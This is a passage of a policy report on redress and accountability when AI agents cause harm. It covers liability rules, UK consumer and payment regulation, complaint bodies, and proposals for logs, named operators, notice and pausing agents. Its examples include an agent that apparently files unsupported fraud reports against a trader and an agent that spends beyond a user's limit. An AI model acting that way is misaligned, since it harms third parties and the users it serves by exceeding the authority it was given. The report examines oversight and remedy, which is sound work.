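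The ruling counts missing evidence against the company that should have it, much as New Zealand's Ombudsman does with agencies that cannot explain their use of AI. A complaint body could do the same with an AI agent company that has deleted its logs.

The Air Canada ruling is limited in three ways. The chatbot only gave wrong information, and it was the passenger who acted on it. Air Canada also owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Mrs Haas is not a customer of the agent company, so a court would first have to decide whether the company owed her a duty of care. Finally, small-claims rulings of this kind do not bind other courts.

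### Developer, operator and user

Three parties can share responsibility for an agent: the developer that trained the model, the operator that put the agent into service, and the user who gave it a task. In the Medicare case OpenAI was all three, so the question of who was responsible hardly arose. In Mrs Haas's case they are three different parties, and each can blame the others.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent that deals with consumers as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected. The CMA also wants someone with appropriate experience to regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers.

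This would cover Moffatt's situation in the UK. It would not obviously cover Mrs Haas, who is a trader, or the traveller, who is not a business. The guidance is also about preventing breaches. According to *Custobots and consumer law*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, the CMA has concentrated on research and guidance while the technology is new.

### Purchases and payments

Agents that spend money raise the question of whether the customer authorised the payment. Suppose Mr Costa gives an agent his card details and asks it to buy a washing machine for up to 600 pounds, and it buys one for 2,000. The law on refunds usually distinguishes payments that a customer authorised from those that a thief made. Mr Costa authorised the agent to pay, but not that much. He would have a weaker case for calling the payment unauthorised if the agent had stayed under 600 pounds but bought a machine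 that did not fit his kitchen.

The UK has not settled who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a wrong payment. In July 2026 the government consulted on whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports that researchers asked 100 finance, payments and risk leaders at British online shops who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, and 24% said it would depend. Yet 72% were already preparing for purchases by agents or planning how to handle them.

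In the United States, customers could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The bank trade body CBA points out in a paper that the federal limits on customers' losses from unauthorised transactions may not apply when a customer gives someone else their card and that person makes payments the customer did not intend. If the courts treat an agent like that person, the customer bears the loss. This reading is plausible, though banks have an interest in it because they would otherwise have to pay.

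The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, expects the problem to grow. In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), it predicts that AI will start transactions and carry out decisions within limits that people agree in advance. The FCA does not plan to replace its main rules on how firms treat customers and which managers answer for failures. But it will review within three to six months which activities it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

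That review matters for complaints because the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and British financial firms, can take only eligible ones. Mr Costa could complain about his bank, but perhaps not about the company that sold him the agent if the FCA does not regulate that company. The ombudsman might then find that the bank did nothing wrong, leaving Mr Costa with the loss.

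Much of the ombudsman's response to the FCA's review concerned complaints that people write with AI. From a small sample, the office estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of people's replies to its initial assessments, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog. The response also covered firms' use of AI (A&O Shearman, *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*, 2026). Disputes over purchases made by AI agents will probably reach the office before Parliament settles who pays.

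### Remedy and follow-up

Mrs Haas needs the site to release her payouts and clear her name, and someone to compensate her for any bookings she lost. The agent company should also look for others in her position. As long as its logs still exist, it could search them for every fraud report its agent has filed and check whether the facts supported each one. Agents may be easier to investigate than officials in this respect, because a complete log records every step, including those that nobody complained about.

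Follow-up is harder with AI agents. Once the benefit office has corrected the rule in Ms Dunne's case, an investigator can read the new rule and be fairly sure that it will work the same way next year. An agent company may replace its model several times in that period. Each new version may lose the fault or bring it back, so the company would have to repeat the 149 replays on each one. An investigator who accepts a promise to fix "the model" should also ask the company to promise replay results for future versions.

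### Four proposals and the objections to them

Some ideas for making redress possible have support in actual cases. Others extend those cases to situations that no complaint body has yet examined.

| Proposal | Support in the case record | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents' logs | Foodinho's database exposed the flaws in its expert report; Air Canada lost partly because it submitted no evidence | That investigators can make sense of an agent's log |
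| One named operator who answers for the agent | *Moffatt*; Australian laws that name an official for automated decisions | That the operator also answers to strangers |
| Notice to the people affected | The delays over the Medicare portal and the Australian payment cancellations | That a company can work out whom its agent harmed |
| Power to pause an agent | The Australian cancellations continued for months after lawyers had raised doubts | That an outside body can judge quickly enough when an agent is dangerous |

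Storing every log is expensive, and logs contain a lot of private information. The log of the traveller's request might include a home address, card details and messages about a divorce. Keeping it for years would make any leak worse, and showing it to Mrs Haas would violate the traveller's privacy. Ezell and colleagues propose storing logs briefly in ordinary use, extending the period once someone opens an investigation, and storing them longer where agents can do more damage, for example by making purchases from people's accounts. That seems a reasonable compromise. The complaint body could read the whole log and tell Mrs Haas only the part that concerns her, as the EU Court requires when a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

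METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days on one investigation, roughly a tenth of the annual budget planned for the Dutch data protection authority's algorithms unit. Investigating a single complaint would cost much less. If one replay costs $2, 149 replays would cost about $300, though rebuilding the right conditions could take an engineer days.

A named operator gives the victim one company to pursue. That company would pay first and could then try to recover the money from the developer or the user. Small companies would object that they cannot repair a model they rent from a much larger company, whose contract may exclude any claim against it. This is a real burden, but the operator chose the model, wrote the standing instructions and holds the logs, while Mrs Haas had no part in any of this.

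A hasty notice may be wrong and alarm people for no reason, so the answer may be for companies to send two notices. They would send a short warning as soon as they have good reason to think their agent has harmed someone, and a full account later. Existing rules mostly require companies to notify regulators. The EU AI Act, for example, makes providers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the authorities rather than to the people harmed.

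Pausing an agent could cut off thousands of people it serves well. An order could instead disable one function, such as filing fraud reports, and leave the others running. Data protection authorities can already restrict how an organisation uses personal data, as the Garante did with Foodinho. Most other complaint bodies have no such power.

A reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, under METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, also criticized voluntary access. It called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel AI companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents, on the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Investigators would then not have to worry about being invited back, but such a law would work only in countries with jurisdiction over the company.

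Lawyers may object that courts already deal with such harm, and that a complaint body could slow a lawsuit or reach a conflicting result. The European Union is also extending product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, to software sold from 9 December 2026. That law covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. Mrs Haas could not access her income for three weeks, and few people would hire a lawyer over that.
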